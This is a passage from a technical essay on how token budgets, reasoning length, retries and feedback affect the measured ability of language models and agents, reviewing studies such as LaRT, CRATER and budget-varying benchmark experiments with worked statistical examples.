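| Language model | Correct out of 30 | Average reasoning tokens | Order by accuracy-only model | Order by LaRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
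| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 15 | 5,168 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | 14 | 5,922 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14 | 8,333 | 3 | 3 |

LaRT ranks the Instruct model, which answered 14 of 30 questions correctly, above the Thinking model, which answered 15. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the Instruct model's greater computation. A difference of one question is well within chance, so neither order is clearly wrong, but LaRT ranks the Instruct model higher for using 15% more tokens, even though it got fewer answers right.

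However, Qwen3-32B wrote far more than either of the other models and stayed last, so length doesn't simply override accuracy. Xu and colleagues see this as evidence that LaRT balances length and accuracy automatically, taking account of which questions each model got right and how long each question usually takes.

### A fast model and a slow model

As an invented example of this balancing, suppose two language models give identical answers. Their answers alone give each model an estimated ability of 0.5, with an error variance of 0.25. One model is a standard deviation faster than average and the other is a standard deviation slower. The correlation between ability and speed is −0.8, and the tester knows both models' speeds exactly.

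An accuracy-only model starts everyone at the population average of 0, with variance 1. It weights that starting point and the evidence by their precisions, 1 and 4, so both get an estimate of (0 + 4 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.40.

In the joint model, the estimate starts at −0.8 for the fast language model and +0.8 for the slow one, with a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, which is a precision of 2.78. The fast model's estimate is then (2.78 × −0.8 + 4 × 0.5) / 6.78, or about −0.03.

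| Language model | Accuracy-only estimate | Joint estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fast (one standard deviation) | 0.40 | −0.03 |
| Average speed | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Slow (one standard deviation) | 0.40 | 0.62 |

The fast model gets a lower ability estimate only because it is fast. To get the same estimate as the slow model, it would need answers that indicate an ability of 1.61 instead of 0.5. On questions with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, that means getting roughly 95% correct instead of 69%.

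The joint estimates are still the better predictions if the correlation really is −0.8. They reduce the average squared error from 0.20 to 0.15, because most fast language models in such a population are weak, and one that seems to have an ability of 0.5 has probably been lucky. But if this fast model really does have an ability of 0.5, which would put it in about the top 1.5% of models that fast, its joint estimate would average −0.03 over repeated tests of the same length, while its accuracy-only estimate would average 0.40.

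LaRT reports speed and competence as two numbers but doesn't fully separate them. When the two are negatively correlated, it raises the competence estimates of slower models, which is the opposite of what a tester worried about slow agents would want. The effect fades with more evidence. With five times as many similar questions, the fast model would get 0.34 and the slow one 0.54. On a short test, a tester could reasonably use the joint estimate to predict future answers and the accuracy-only estimate to rank models, and list latent speed in a separate column.

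### Is reasoning length evidence of ability?

Xu and colleagues would object that reasoning length is legitimate evidence. Developers have trained reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 to reason at length because it improves their answers. Xu and colleagues treat length as part of what a tester should measure because it is determined by the language model itself, whereas the operator sets how much computation ordinary software uses. They also point out that LaRT does not change the definition of ability, since it links ability to correct answers in the same way as a standard item response model. Length only adds information about where in the population a language model is likely to be. It can help even on questions that almost every model gets right or almost every model gets wrong, where the answers do little to distinguish the models.

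This is a good defence of LaRT as a forecasting tool, but weaker support for Xu and colleagues' further suggestion that the model gives insight into the "expected marginal gain in ability" from the computation that language models choose to use. A correlation between different models can't measure what one model gains by reasoning longer, just as comparing typists can't show what happens when one of them speeds up. The 2025 sample ranged from GPT-2 and Llama 2 to models trained specifically to reason, such as QwQ-32B, so reasoning length partly reflects a model's generation. Xu and colleagues noticed that some language models produced no valid reasoning on AIME25 and gave short wrong answers, which would also strengthen the negative correlation.

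The effect of changing the length of one model's reasoning depends on the questions. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment in which Muennighoff and colleagues forced a language model to continue past the point where it tried to conclude. Its score on AIME24 rose from 50% to 57%, or about two more questions out of 30. But *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports essentially flat accuracy on MATH-500 from 256 tokens of thinking upwards. LaRT found that longer reasoning went with higher ability on MATH-500, which may be more because abler models reason at greater length than because the extra length improves their answers.

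A language model can also be both brief and very good. A later study, *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026), compared ten language models on MATH questions. The stronger models generally wrote longer responses, as LaRT would predict, but the strongest, Gemma4-31B, answered 97.3% correctly in about 600 tokens on average. A joint model with a strong negative correlation between speed and ability would lower its estimate of Gemma4-31B's ability because the responses were short.

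Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some language models reason at length on hard questions and still get them wrong, which may violate the assumption that one correlation holds for every model. They suggest allowing for different groups of models, with separate distributions of length for right and wrong answers. They also acknowledge that LaRT treats language models as independent draws from a population, although many share a family, such as Qwen or Llama. The correlation therefore rests on fewer than 138 independent cases.

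### Answers that never finish

LaRT also treats every recorded length as the full length, even when a response was cut off at the 10,240-token limit. Qwen3-32B averaged 8,333 tokens, so it probably hit the limit on several questions. Without the limit, those responses might have run to 11,000 tokens or 50,000, and some might have ended in correct answers.

How common this is depends on the language model. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) found that one reasoning model was still unfinished at 4,096 tokens on 22% of a sample of 50 MATH-500 problems. Its response lengths fell into two clusters, with 22 responses under 750 tokens and 11 over 4,000. LaRT's length formula uses a log-normal distribution, which has only one peak, so it would describe such a model poorly even without a token limit.

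CRATER, a model by Jiang and colleagues, explicitly accounts for unfinished responses. It adapts a method from medical statistics for studies in which patients may die of one of several causes or still be alive at the end. In CRATER, the competing outcomes are finishing with a right answer and finishing with a wrong one. At each token count, each outcome has its own rate among the responses still running. The model treats a response cut off at the limit only as unfinished up to that point. For every token budget, the fitted model gives the probabilities that a response is right, wrong or unfinished, which add up to one.

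They collected ten responses from each language model to each of 2,787 questions, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. They fitted CRATER to 1,400 of the questions and tested its predictions on the other 1,387. The weaker models mostly failed by finishing with wrong answers, while most of the stronger ones more often failed by running out of tokens. A larger token budget could help only with the second kind of failure, and a plain percentage correct doesn't distinguish the two. Even then, the prospects get worse as a response gets longer, because in all ten models the rate of correct finishes rose early and then fell. Holding these rates constant over the token count increased the squared prediction error on new questions by about 3%, so accounting for timing improved the predictions modestly.

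CRATER has no latent variables for ability or speed, so it doesn't by itself put language models on a common scale. It also calculates results for smaller budgets by replaying responses written under the 4,096-token limit. Like a score curve drawn from one set of long runs, this doesn't account for how a model might plan around a smaller limit.

### Ability as a function of the budget

To find out what using more tokens does, a tester has to vary the token allowance. In a hypothetical design that could fit into a joint model, the tester randomly assigns an allowance to each question and tells the language model what it is. The language model then answers the same questions again under other allowances, with no memory of its earlier attempts. Because the assignment is random, hard questions don't systematically get larger allowances, and differences in results between allowances reflect the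 allowance itself.

The model replaces the single ability *θ* with one that depends on the allowance *c*:

*θ*(*c*) = *θ*₀ + *g* log₂(*c* / 4,000)

Here *θ*₀ is ability with 4,000 tokens and *g* is the gain from each doubling of the allowance. A realistic model would need a curve that levels off, since ability can't rise forever. The length of a response can also depend on the allowance. The tester treats unfinished responses as cut off, like the unfinished items in the 60-second example.

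Suppose a slow and a quick language model both have *θ*₀ = 0.6, but *g* is 0.3 for the slow one and 0.05 for the quick one. As the allowance rises from 1,000 to 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, the slow model's median length goes from 900 to 2,500 to 7,000, and the quick one's from 500 to 600 to 650. With *a* = 1, *b* = 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for log length, the results are as follows.

| Allowance | Language model | Finishes | Right if it finishes | Score |
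|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Slow | 58% | 50% | 29% |
| 1,000 | Quick | 92% | 69% | 63% |
| 4,000 | Slow | 83% | 73% | 60% |
| 4,000 | Quick | Nearly 100% | 73% | 73% |
| 16,000 | Slow | 95% | 88% | 84% |
| 16,000 | Quick | Nearly 100% | 76% | 76% |

At a budget of 4,000 tokens, the two models have the same ability, and their 13-point difference in score comes entirely from unfinished responses. A tester who used only that budget would miss that the slow model gains far more from a larger one and overtakes the quick model by the time the budget reaches 16,000 tokens. The tester couldn't infer this from a correlation across other language models either, because each model has its own *g*.

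The "score" column requires no assumption about how unfinished responses would have ended, because they had not succeeded within the budget. The "right if it finishes" column is harder to interpret because the example assumes that the missing answers would have been right as often as the finished ones. The falling rate of correct finishes in CRATER suggests that this assumption is often too optimistic. A better version would combine *θ*(*c*) with CRATER's separate rates for right and wrong finishes.

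The random allowances also measure only the effect of allowing more tokens, not the effect of using them. Token use still varies within the allowance, and the language model may use more on questions that are difficult for it. For someone setting a budget, though, the effect of the allowance is usually what matters.

*GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, estimates something close to *θ*(*c*) by treating each language model at each of its "thinking" settings as a separate test taker. Moving from the low to the medium setting raised ability by an average of 0.42 on spatial and intuitive tasks and 0.17 on tasks about obeying constraints. Moving from medium to high added 0.21 on constraints but only 0.12 or 0.13 on spatial tasks, so the value of extra thinking varied with the kind of task as well as the model. However, each developer defines its own settings,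 so one company's "high" may allow far more tokens than another's.

When ability depends on the budget, an estimate of it has to state the conditions it applies to. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) defines its success rate for a stated task distribution, environment, scaffold and budget, not as "an intrinsic property of the model". Its budgets are upper limits, as high as 393,216 output tokens for one agent run in the basic setting, and a run can use far fewer tokens.

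### Agents that act over many steps

LaRT and CRATER cover single answers to mathematics questions. No published study appears to have fitted a joint model of ability and spending to agents that act over many steps, where the data are messier. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that a coding agent's most expensive run at a problem typically costs about twice as much as its cheapest. An item response model can also include cost for a different purpose. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) adds a cost term when choosing test questions, which cuts the tokens needed for testing to about a tenth, but it doesn't estimate what the tested models gain from their own spending.

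The nearest relative for agents comes from Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, who splits an agent's ability into three parts:

*θ* = language model + scaffold + the particular pair

The last part accounts for cases where a scaffold suits one language model and not another. For instance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result on SWE-bench Verified, 53%, with one company's scaffold, but GPT-4o scored only 26% with that scaffold and 38% to 39% with two others. Bulut fitted the model to 166 sets of results on SWE-bench Verified and 143 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands.

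| Data | Language model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all results | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, overlapping results | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all results | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The figures are shares of the variation in ability. The "overlapping" row includes only language models that appear with at least two scaffolds, and scaffolds that appear with at least two language models. In the full SWE-bench data, 93 of 111 language models appear with a single scaffold, so the data provide little basis for separating the language model's contribution from the scaffold's. The same problem would affect Jo and Wilson's term for outside influences if each language model always ran on the same servers.

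Bulut's model has no term for time or spending. He notes that differences in the number of attempts allowed end up in the pair term, along with scaffold versions, prompts and chance. Even results with the same language model and scaffold labels differed by more than measurement error could explain. If a scaffold always allows many retries, their effect would presumably enter the scaffold's share instead, and a buyer would mistake a large budget for good software. The teams also chose their own combinations and submitted their own results, so Bulut doesn't interpret any of the shares as causal.

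Adding a budget term to Bulut's equation would be simple, but estimating it would require results for the same agent under different budgets, with each budget recorded. Bulut asks leaderboard maintainers to record the attempt budget and scaffold version in a fixed format, and to keep the result of every attempt.

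## Experiments that vary the budget

Adding a budget to Bulut's equation would require data on how the same agents perform at different budgets. McFadyen and colleagues collected such data for 12 language models with one scaffold, using long runs from which they could get the score at any smaller budget.

### The design

The main experiment used three successive models from each of two companies: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, released between May 2025 and March 2026. The design was fully crossed, so every model attempted every benchmark under every condition, with the same scaffold. There were five benchmarks:

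- Terminal-Bench 2.0 (86 of its tasks)
- SWE-Bench Pro (100 software-engineering tasks from real projects)
- FrontierMath (12 expert-level mathematics problems)
- Humanity's Last Exam (100 hard questions from many academic fields)
- HealthBench Hard (100 medical conversations, marked against doctors' checklists)

The agent could run programs on the first three but had no tools on the other two. The researchers left out the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam because an agent that can keep submitting answers would eventually guess correctly.

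Each run was capped at 5 to 30 million tokens, counting everything the model read and wrote. When the conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. The agent could submit up to 999 answers in a run, but a second language model ended the run if three or more in a row were essentially the same.

The two conditions differed in what the agent was told after each submission. Without feedback, it was told only that its answer had been saved. With oracle feedback, it was told whether the answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct one. Each model attempted each task five times in each condition, for about 24,000 runs in all.

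McFadyen and colleagues also reused AISI's results from two cybersecurity tests. In the first, ten models attempted a set of 71 short tasks with a cap of 50 million tokens. In the second, The Last Ones, five models attempted a single long exercise, scored in 32 steps, with a cap of 100 million tokens.

In the score curve, a run counts as correct from its first correct submission onwards. HealthBench gives partial credit, so a run there receives its best score from the point where it first reached that score. A run without feedback therefore gets credit for any correct answer among its submissions, even if the agent did not know which one was correct.

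### Gains beyond the usual budget

The researchers looked for the usual budgets in 61 published sources, of which 42 gave no token limit and 57 gave no cost limit. The table shows the average gain from raising each benchmark's usual budget (the upper end, where sources differed) to the experiment's cap. The ± figures appear to be standard deviations across the six models. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget, which makes the benchmarks easier to compare.

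| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

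The two large gains varied a lot between models. The FrontierMath figure is also imprecise because 11.7 percentage points on a set of 12 problems amounts to only about 1.4 problems.

Relative to the increase in budget, performance on Terminal-Bench rose nearly as steeply as on FrontierMath. It looks almost as flat as SWE-Bench Pro in the fourth column because its budget rose by only 37%. Its starting budget of 7.3 million tokens was also generous. Terminal-Bench limits each task by clock time, and the models used that many tokens within the longest limit, 3.3 hours, whereas the median task allows 15 minutes. AISI counted from 1 million tokens instead and reported that a tenfold increase raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%, which is compatible with the same curves.

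Scores on HealthBench didn't improve even with a budget 625 times larger. When a curve is this flat, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, considers the raw score sufficient, given a reasonable amount of spending. McFadyen and colleagues suspect that extra tokens help where the agent can use them to search, revise and check its work, as it can with code. Thinking for longer won't supply a medical fact the agent doesn't know. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) similarly found that longer reasoning did not reliably help with questions that depend on knowledge. But McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge that the scaffold or the marking could also explain the flat curve.

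To judge whether a curve had reached a plateau, they compared the score at the cap with the score at half the cap:

growth = [*s*(cap) − *s*(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

A model counted as having plateaued if its score rose by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in budget, or about 0.3 points per doubling. By this rule, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the short cybersecurity tasks at 50 million. On HealthBench, all six had plateaued within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens.

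One or two runs can change how the rule classifies a curve. With 100 tasks and five runs per task, a curve is "flat" if there is one success in the second half of the budget and "rising" if there are two. On FrontierMath, one success in the second half is enough to make the curve "rising". So it isn't surprising that SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern in which models had reached a plateau.

A plateau doesn't show why a score stopped rising. On The Last Ones, the scores of the oldest and newest models both levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues think the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had reached the limit of what it could do, whereas the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, was already completing most of the steps.

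The experiment above used only one scaffold, but the choice of scaffold matters too. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Terminal-Bench with different scaffolds and raised its time limits by up to 32 times. Under the standard limits, more than half of all failed runs ended in a timeout. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex scaffold than with the simpler Terminus-2, but most of this gap disappeared when both had more time. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. A tester who used only the standard limits would have mistaken a slow scaffold for a less capable one. Even with more time, the smaller open models levelled off at lower scores, and for most agents few of the remaining failures were timeouts.

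### Reach, efficiency and reliability

Newer models generally had higher score curves. McFadyen and colleagues split this progress into three parts:

- Reach is the share of tasks that a model "unlocks" by solving them in at least two runs.
- Efficiency is the number of output tokens a model needs to solve a task it has unlocked, taking the median over its successful runs.
- Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks a model has unlocked.

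For each benchmark, they fitted a separate regression for each part:

outcome = *c*₀ + *c*₁*g* + *c*₂*π* + *c*₃*gπ* + *ε*

*g* is the model's release date, scaled so that the oldest and newest models are one unit apart. *π* is the median success rate of models on the task, which is higher for easier tasks, and *ε* is noise. The coefficient *c*₁ is the change from the oldest to the newest model on a task of average difficulty, and *c*₃ shows whether that change differed on harder tasks. In the efficiency regression, the outcome is the logarithm of the token count, and each task has its own baseline.

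The table converts *c*₁ into percentage points and percentages. "No clear change" means that the coefficient was not statistically significant.

| Benchmark | Reach | Tokens per solved task | Tokens, only tasks all models unlock | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short cybersecurity tasks | +49 points | −75% | −60% | +22 points |
| FrontierMath | +63 points | No clear change | Too few tasks | +61 points |
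| Terminal-Bench | +25 points | −33% | −39% | +15 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | No clear change | No clear change | +22 points |
| HealthBench | +10 points | −49% | −37% | No clear change |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | −19% | −22% | +10 points |

Reach improved on all six benchmarks. On the cybersecurity tasks, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, it improved most on the harder tasks. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that progress came mainly from reach and reliability rather than efficiency. A safer conclusion is that efficiency improved on fewer benchmarks, because points of reach and percentages of tokens are on different scales, and a 60% to 75% cut in tokens within about a year is substantial. AISI also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, which the averages obscure.

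Efficiency can be measured only on solved tasks because a failed run doesn't show how many tokens success would have taken. An agent that fails at 10 million tokens might have needed 11 million, or might never have succeeded. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) treats such a run as censored, the statistical term for an outcome that was cut off. Treating the resources used in failed runs as the amount needed for a solution would reward agents that give up. In *DeltaML-Bench* (2026), a test on machine-learning research tasks, Claude with one scaffold stopped after an average of 0.8 of the 12 hours allowed. It succeeded in only 19.8% of runs, so its short runs were not a sign of efficiency.

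Averaging token use over solved tasks only can make a better model look less efficient. In a hypothetical example, an old model solves 50 easy tasks with 100,000 tokens each. A new model solves the same 50 with 60,000 tokens each, and also solves 50 hard tasks that the old model can't, with a million tokens each. The new model averages 530,000 tokens per solved task, more than five times the old model's average, even though it uses 40% fewer tokens on every task that both can solve.

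The separate baseline for each task in the regression should remove much of this distortion. McFadyen and colleagues also repeated the analysis using only tasks that all the models had unlocked. The token savings remained on the same four benchmarks, as the table shows. This is a good check on the overall direction, but it kept only 27 of the 71 cybersecurity tasks and 22 of the 100 HealthBench tasks, and FrontierMath had too few such tasks to analyse. Whether the savings were larger on easy or hard tasks depended on which tasks the analysis included.

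Both analyses have another bias because they use only successful runs. If a slow model succeeds only when a run happens to go quickly, its median will look too low. Deleting unfinished items made the slower person in the 60-second example look faster for the same reason. A better analysis would treat unsuccessful runs as censored, as CRATER does with unfinished responses.

The efficiency regression resembles van der Linden's model of response times. Both explain the logarithm of time or tokens by a baseline for each task and a tendency of the test taker. However, McFadyen and colleagues estimate a trend across release dates, whereas van der Linden estimates a latent speed for each person and uses the times of both right and wrong answers. McFadyen and colleagues also fit their three regressions separately, without a correlation between ability and speed. Their method therefore doesn't raise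 a slow model's competence estimate on the grounds that slow models tend to be good, as LaRT could. This is an advantage for testers who want to avoid mistaking slowness for competence.

A single ability in an item response model would produce both reach and reliability, so the two are less distinct than they sound. A model with a 20% chance of success per run has a 26% chance of unlocking a task in five runs and 62% in ten, so its reach more than doubles just because the tester ran it more often. Comparing reach fairly therefore means giving every model the same number of runs as well as the same budget.

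### Resubmission and oracle feedback

Success rates rose on all five benchmarks when agents could submit more than one answer. The table compares the success rate at the first submission with the highest rate reached later. HealthBench's partial scores are converted to pass or fail here.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with oracle feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 points | 25.2 points |
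| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 points | 16.0 points |
| HealthBench | 12.7 points | 15.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench | 8.4 points | 12.4 points |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 points | 7.5 points |

When the researchers compared the two conditions on the same tasks, feedback had a statistically clear effect on eventual success only for Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, agents kept gaining for 12 or 13 submissions, mostly short answers. On FrontierMath and HealthBench, the first three submissions produced 90% of the gain. This may explain why results on HealthBench improved with resubmission but not with a larger budget, since a few short answers use few tokens.

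Most runs without feedback ended because the agent was repeating itself, not because it had run out of tokens. This happened in 92% of runs on SWE-Bench Pro and 98% on Humanity's Last Exam, though about a third of runs on Terminal-Bench did reach the cap. Raising the cap therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will use more tokens. joelbkr's *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs* reports a similar problem in PostTrainBench, which gives agents ten hours to improve a language model. Several agents stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher.

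One objection is that oracle feedback is rare in practice. Someone who asks an agent a research question can't tell it whether each answer is right, because they don't know the answer themselves. McFadyen and colleagues accept this for open-ended expert questions but point out that some work can be checked, for example by running code or verifying a formal proof. Even then, a programmer's own tests may miss errors that the benchmark's hidden tests would catch.

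The objection is strongest for Humanity's Last Exam, where feedback nearly tripled the gain from resubmission. It is weaker for the FrontierMath result, because raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.4 points without feedback and 11.9 with it.

The runs without feedback also depend on the answer key, because a run counts as a success if any of its submissions is correct. A user would normally receive only one answer, so McFadyen and colleagues rescored these runs by the first or last answer, which lowered success rates on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

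On SWE-Bench Pro, they report no drop, because models settled on correct answers and stayed with them. This can be true only of the last answers, since resubmission had added 12.7 points to the score of the first answers. The result is still encouraging, because a user who accepted the agent's final version would have received the whole gain without telling the agent anything. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submitted answers also recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

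### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

A curve that counts any correct answer can't fall, so it can't show whether extra reasoning does harm. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes many studies in which accuracy rose with the length of reasoning and then declined. Some of this decline could arise because hard questions lead to both long reasoning and wrong answers. Researchers have to control the length of reasoning to find its effect.

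*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) varied a model's thinking budget from 500 to 16,000 tokens in steps of 500. If the model tried to finish early, the experimenters added the word "Wait" to keep it thinking, and at the limit they forced it to stop. Beyond about 7,000 tokens, additional thinking turned more right answers into wrong ones than wrong answers into right ones. This happened at lower budgets on easier problems.

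Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, cut each model's reasoning into steps and made the model answer after each step. They mainly tested models on questions about images. One model, MM-Eureka, got 72.8% of a mathematics benchmark right at the end of its reasoning, but would have got 82.4% if it had always stopped at its first correct answer. The 9.6-point difference consists of questions that the model had answered correctly and then got wrong.

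Nobody could stop a model at the right moment without the answer key, and a model that answers many times has more chances to guess correctly. Caldarella and colleagues reply that models lost correct answers more often on free-form questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where lucky guesses are easier. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but it probably accounts for some of the 82.4%. The gap also indicates how much higher a model can score when any correct answer counts than when only its last answer does.

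Whether longer reasoning lowers accuracy depends on the task. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), accuracy fell with longer reasoning on tasks designed to cause such a drop, such as counting problems with irrelevant details, but stayed high on standard arithmetic benchmarks.

These studies lengthened a single stretch of thought, so they don't show that large budgets are harmful for agents. McFadyen and colleagues limited reasoning to 16,000 tokens per call, so their larger budgets mostly allowed more calls. An agent that runs a program after each change gets new evidence, which a model that is only thinking doesn't. This may explain why agents kept correct answers on SWE-Bench Pro but often lost them on HealthBench. For work that the agent can't check, a tester should plot the score of the answer the agent would submit at each budget, and accept that the score may fall as the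 budget grows.

### One long run or several short ones

A tester can spend a fixed budget serially, on one long run, or in parallel, on several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the tokens, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded (pass@10). The table gives the average results at each benchmark's cap and the total budget at which ten runs began to do better than one.

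| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs | Ten runs do better from |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 tokens |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million tokens |

Splitting the budget helped most on the two benchmarks without tools, where a complete attempt is short. On the other benchmarks, each run needs many steps before it can succeed, so dividing the budget among ten runs works worse than giving it all to one run until the total budget is large.

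A language model marked the answers on those two benchmarks, so ten attempts might simply have given it more chances to mark one too generously. McFadyen and colleagues tested this by having two stronger models re-mark a sample. On Humanity's Last Exam, the original marker had wrongly accepted 1 of 2,186 incorrect submissions, an error rate that could add at most about half a point over ten attempts. The HealthBench marks were much noisier, but the errors went in both directions about equally.

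Newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, the three newest of the six models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. A test that allows many short runs could therefore make an older model look closer to a newer one than a test with a single long run would.

The distinction between serial and parallel use of a budget also depends on the scaffold. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, joelbkr reports that scores within a single attempt usually levelled off, while the best score across attempts kept improving as the number of attempts grew. Since agents can see their scores on those tasks, a scaffold could make the attempts one after another within a single run and keep the best result. The run's score would then keep rising with no change to the language model.

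### Time horizons at different budgets

AISI also examined how the token budget affects time horizons. Its 80% horizon is the length of task, in working time for a human expert, at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models on the short cybersecurity tasks, increasing the budget twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, lengthened the estimated horizon about sevenfold, from about 2 hours to about 14 hours.

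Progress also appeared faster with a larger budget. For models released over the past year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every five months at the smaller budget, for example, they would double about every three months at the larger one. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so tests with a fixed small budget increasingly understated what models could do.

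Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found a related pattern in published results from several other benchmarks. Extra tokens brought diminishing returns in every release period, but the best score generally occurred at a higher token count over time. Because this comparison is between different models, it can't show what any one of them would gain from a larger budget.

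The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that the longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours and that only six take eight hours or more. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. According to the same post, AISI kept the cap at 2.5 million tokens partly because success rates without it were so high that horizons became impossible to calculate. AISI's later analysis used a statistical fit that can still produce a horizon when agents solve nearly everything, but the result then depends heavily on the fit's assumptions. The evidence that larger budgets lengthen horizons is strong, but the exact horizon at 50 million tokens, and therefore the 60% figure, is much less certain.

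AISI explains the effect by a link between human time and tokens. For 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, it plotted the fewest tokens that any agent had used to solve the task against the time a skilled person would take. The relation is a power law:

tokens needed ≈ *k* × (human time)^*e*

with an exponent *e* of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. At 1.0, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens, and at 0.7 it needs about 1.6 times as many. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first.

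*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found a similar relation on mathematical programming puzzles. For GPT-5.4, the tokens used per correct answer rose with human solving time to the power 0.64. Human time explained about 54% of the variation in the logarithm of the token count, so it is a rough guide to the budget a single task needs. The analysis left out puzzles the model solved less than half the time, which could understate the tokens that hard puzzles need. AISI's plot has a similar weakness because it can't include tasks that no agent has solved.

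AISI illustrates its power law by saying that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week's work. These figures don't match the exponent. An hour-long task is 60 times as long as a one-minute task, so it should take 18 to 60 times as many tokens, but in AISI's illustration it takes about a thousand times as many. The illustration would fit better if the exponent of 0.7 described how human time rises with tokens, rather than the reverse. Until AISI publishes the full analysis, testers shouldn't use the formula to set budgets for tasks much longer than those in the data.

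### Equal tokens and equal dollars

All these comparisons match models by tokens, but buyers pay in dollars. If one model costs $1 per million tokens and another costs $5, a $10 budget buys 10 million tokens from the first and 2 million from the second. On a benchmark where a tenfold increase in tokens adds 12 points, that fivefold difference gives the cheaper model an advantage of about 8 points, enough to reverse many rankings. On HealthBench it would make almost no difference, because scores there barely change with the number of tokens.

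Giving agents equal token budgets can also be unfair, because some take more time per token than others. In one comparison in *AlphaDiana* (2026), a language model with an agent scaffold used 24.6% fewer output tokens than the same model answering directly, but took 49.6% longer.

Tokens are still a sensible unit for studying how the same model's performance changes with a larger budget, as McFadyen and colleagues did. Token counts don't change when prices do, and anyone who knows the prices can convert them to dollars later. The conversion requires separate counts of input and output tokens, since these usually have different prices. Ranking different models at equal token budgets is harder to defend, because it leaves out a small model's low price per token, which is one of its main advantages.

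## What retries add to a score

Counting a task as solved if any of ten runs succeeds can triple an agent's score or leave it unchanged. The gain depends on how likely the agent is to fail a task again after failing it once, which can differ greatly between two agents with the same single-run score.

### Counting repeated runs

Suppose an agent completes a certain task with probability *p*, and its runs at that task are independent. Then

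pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^k = *p*^*k*

cost per success = cost per run / *p*

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. For a single run, both equal *p*, the chance that the run succeeds. As *k* grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. For a whole benchmark, the tester averages each measure over the tasks. Cost per success is total spending, including spending on failed runs, divided by the number of successes.

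The tester doesn't know *p*, only that *m* of *n* runs succeeded. Putting *m*/*n* into the formulas gives answers that are on average too low for pass@k and too high for pass^k. The unbiased estimators are

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *m*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k ≈ C(*m*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

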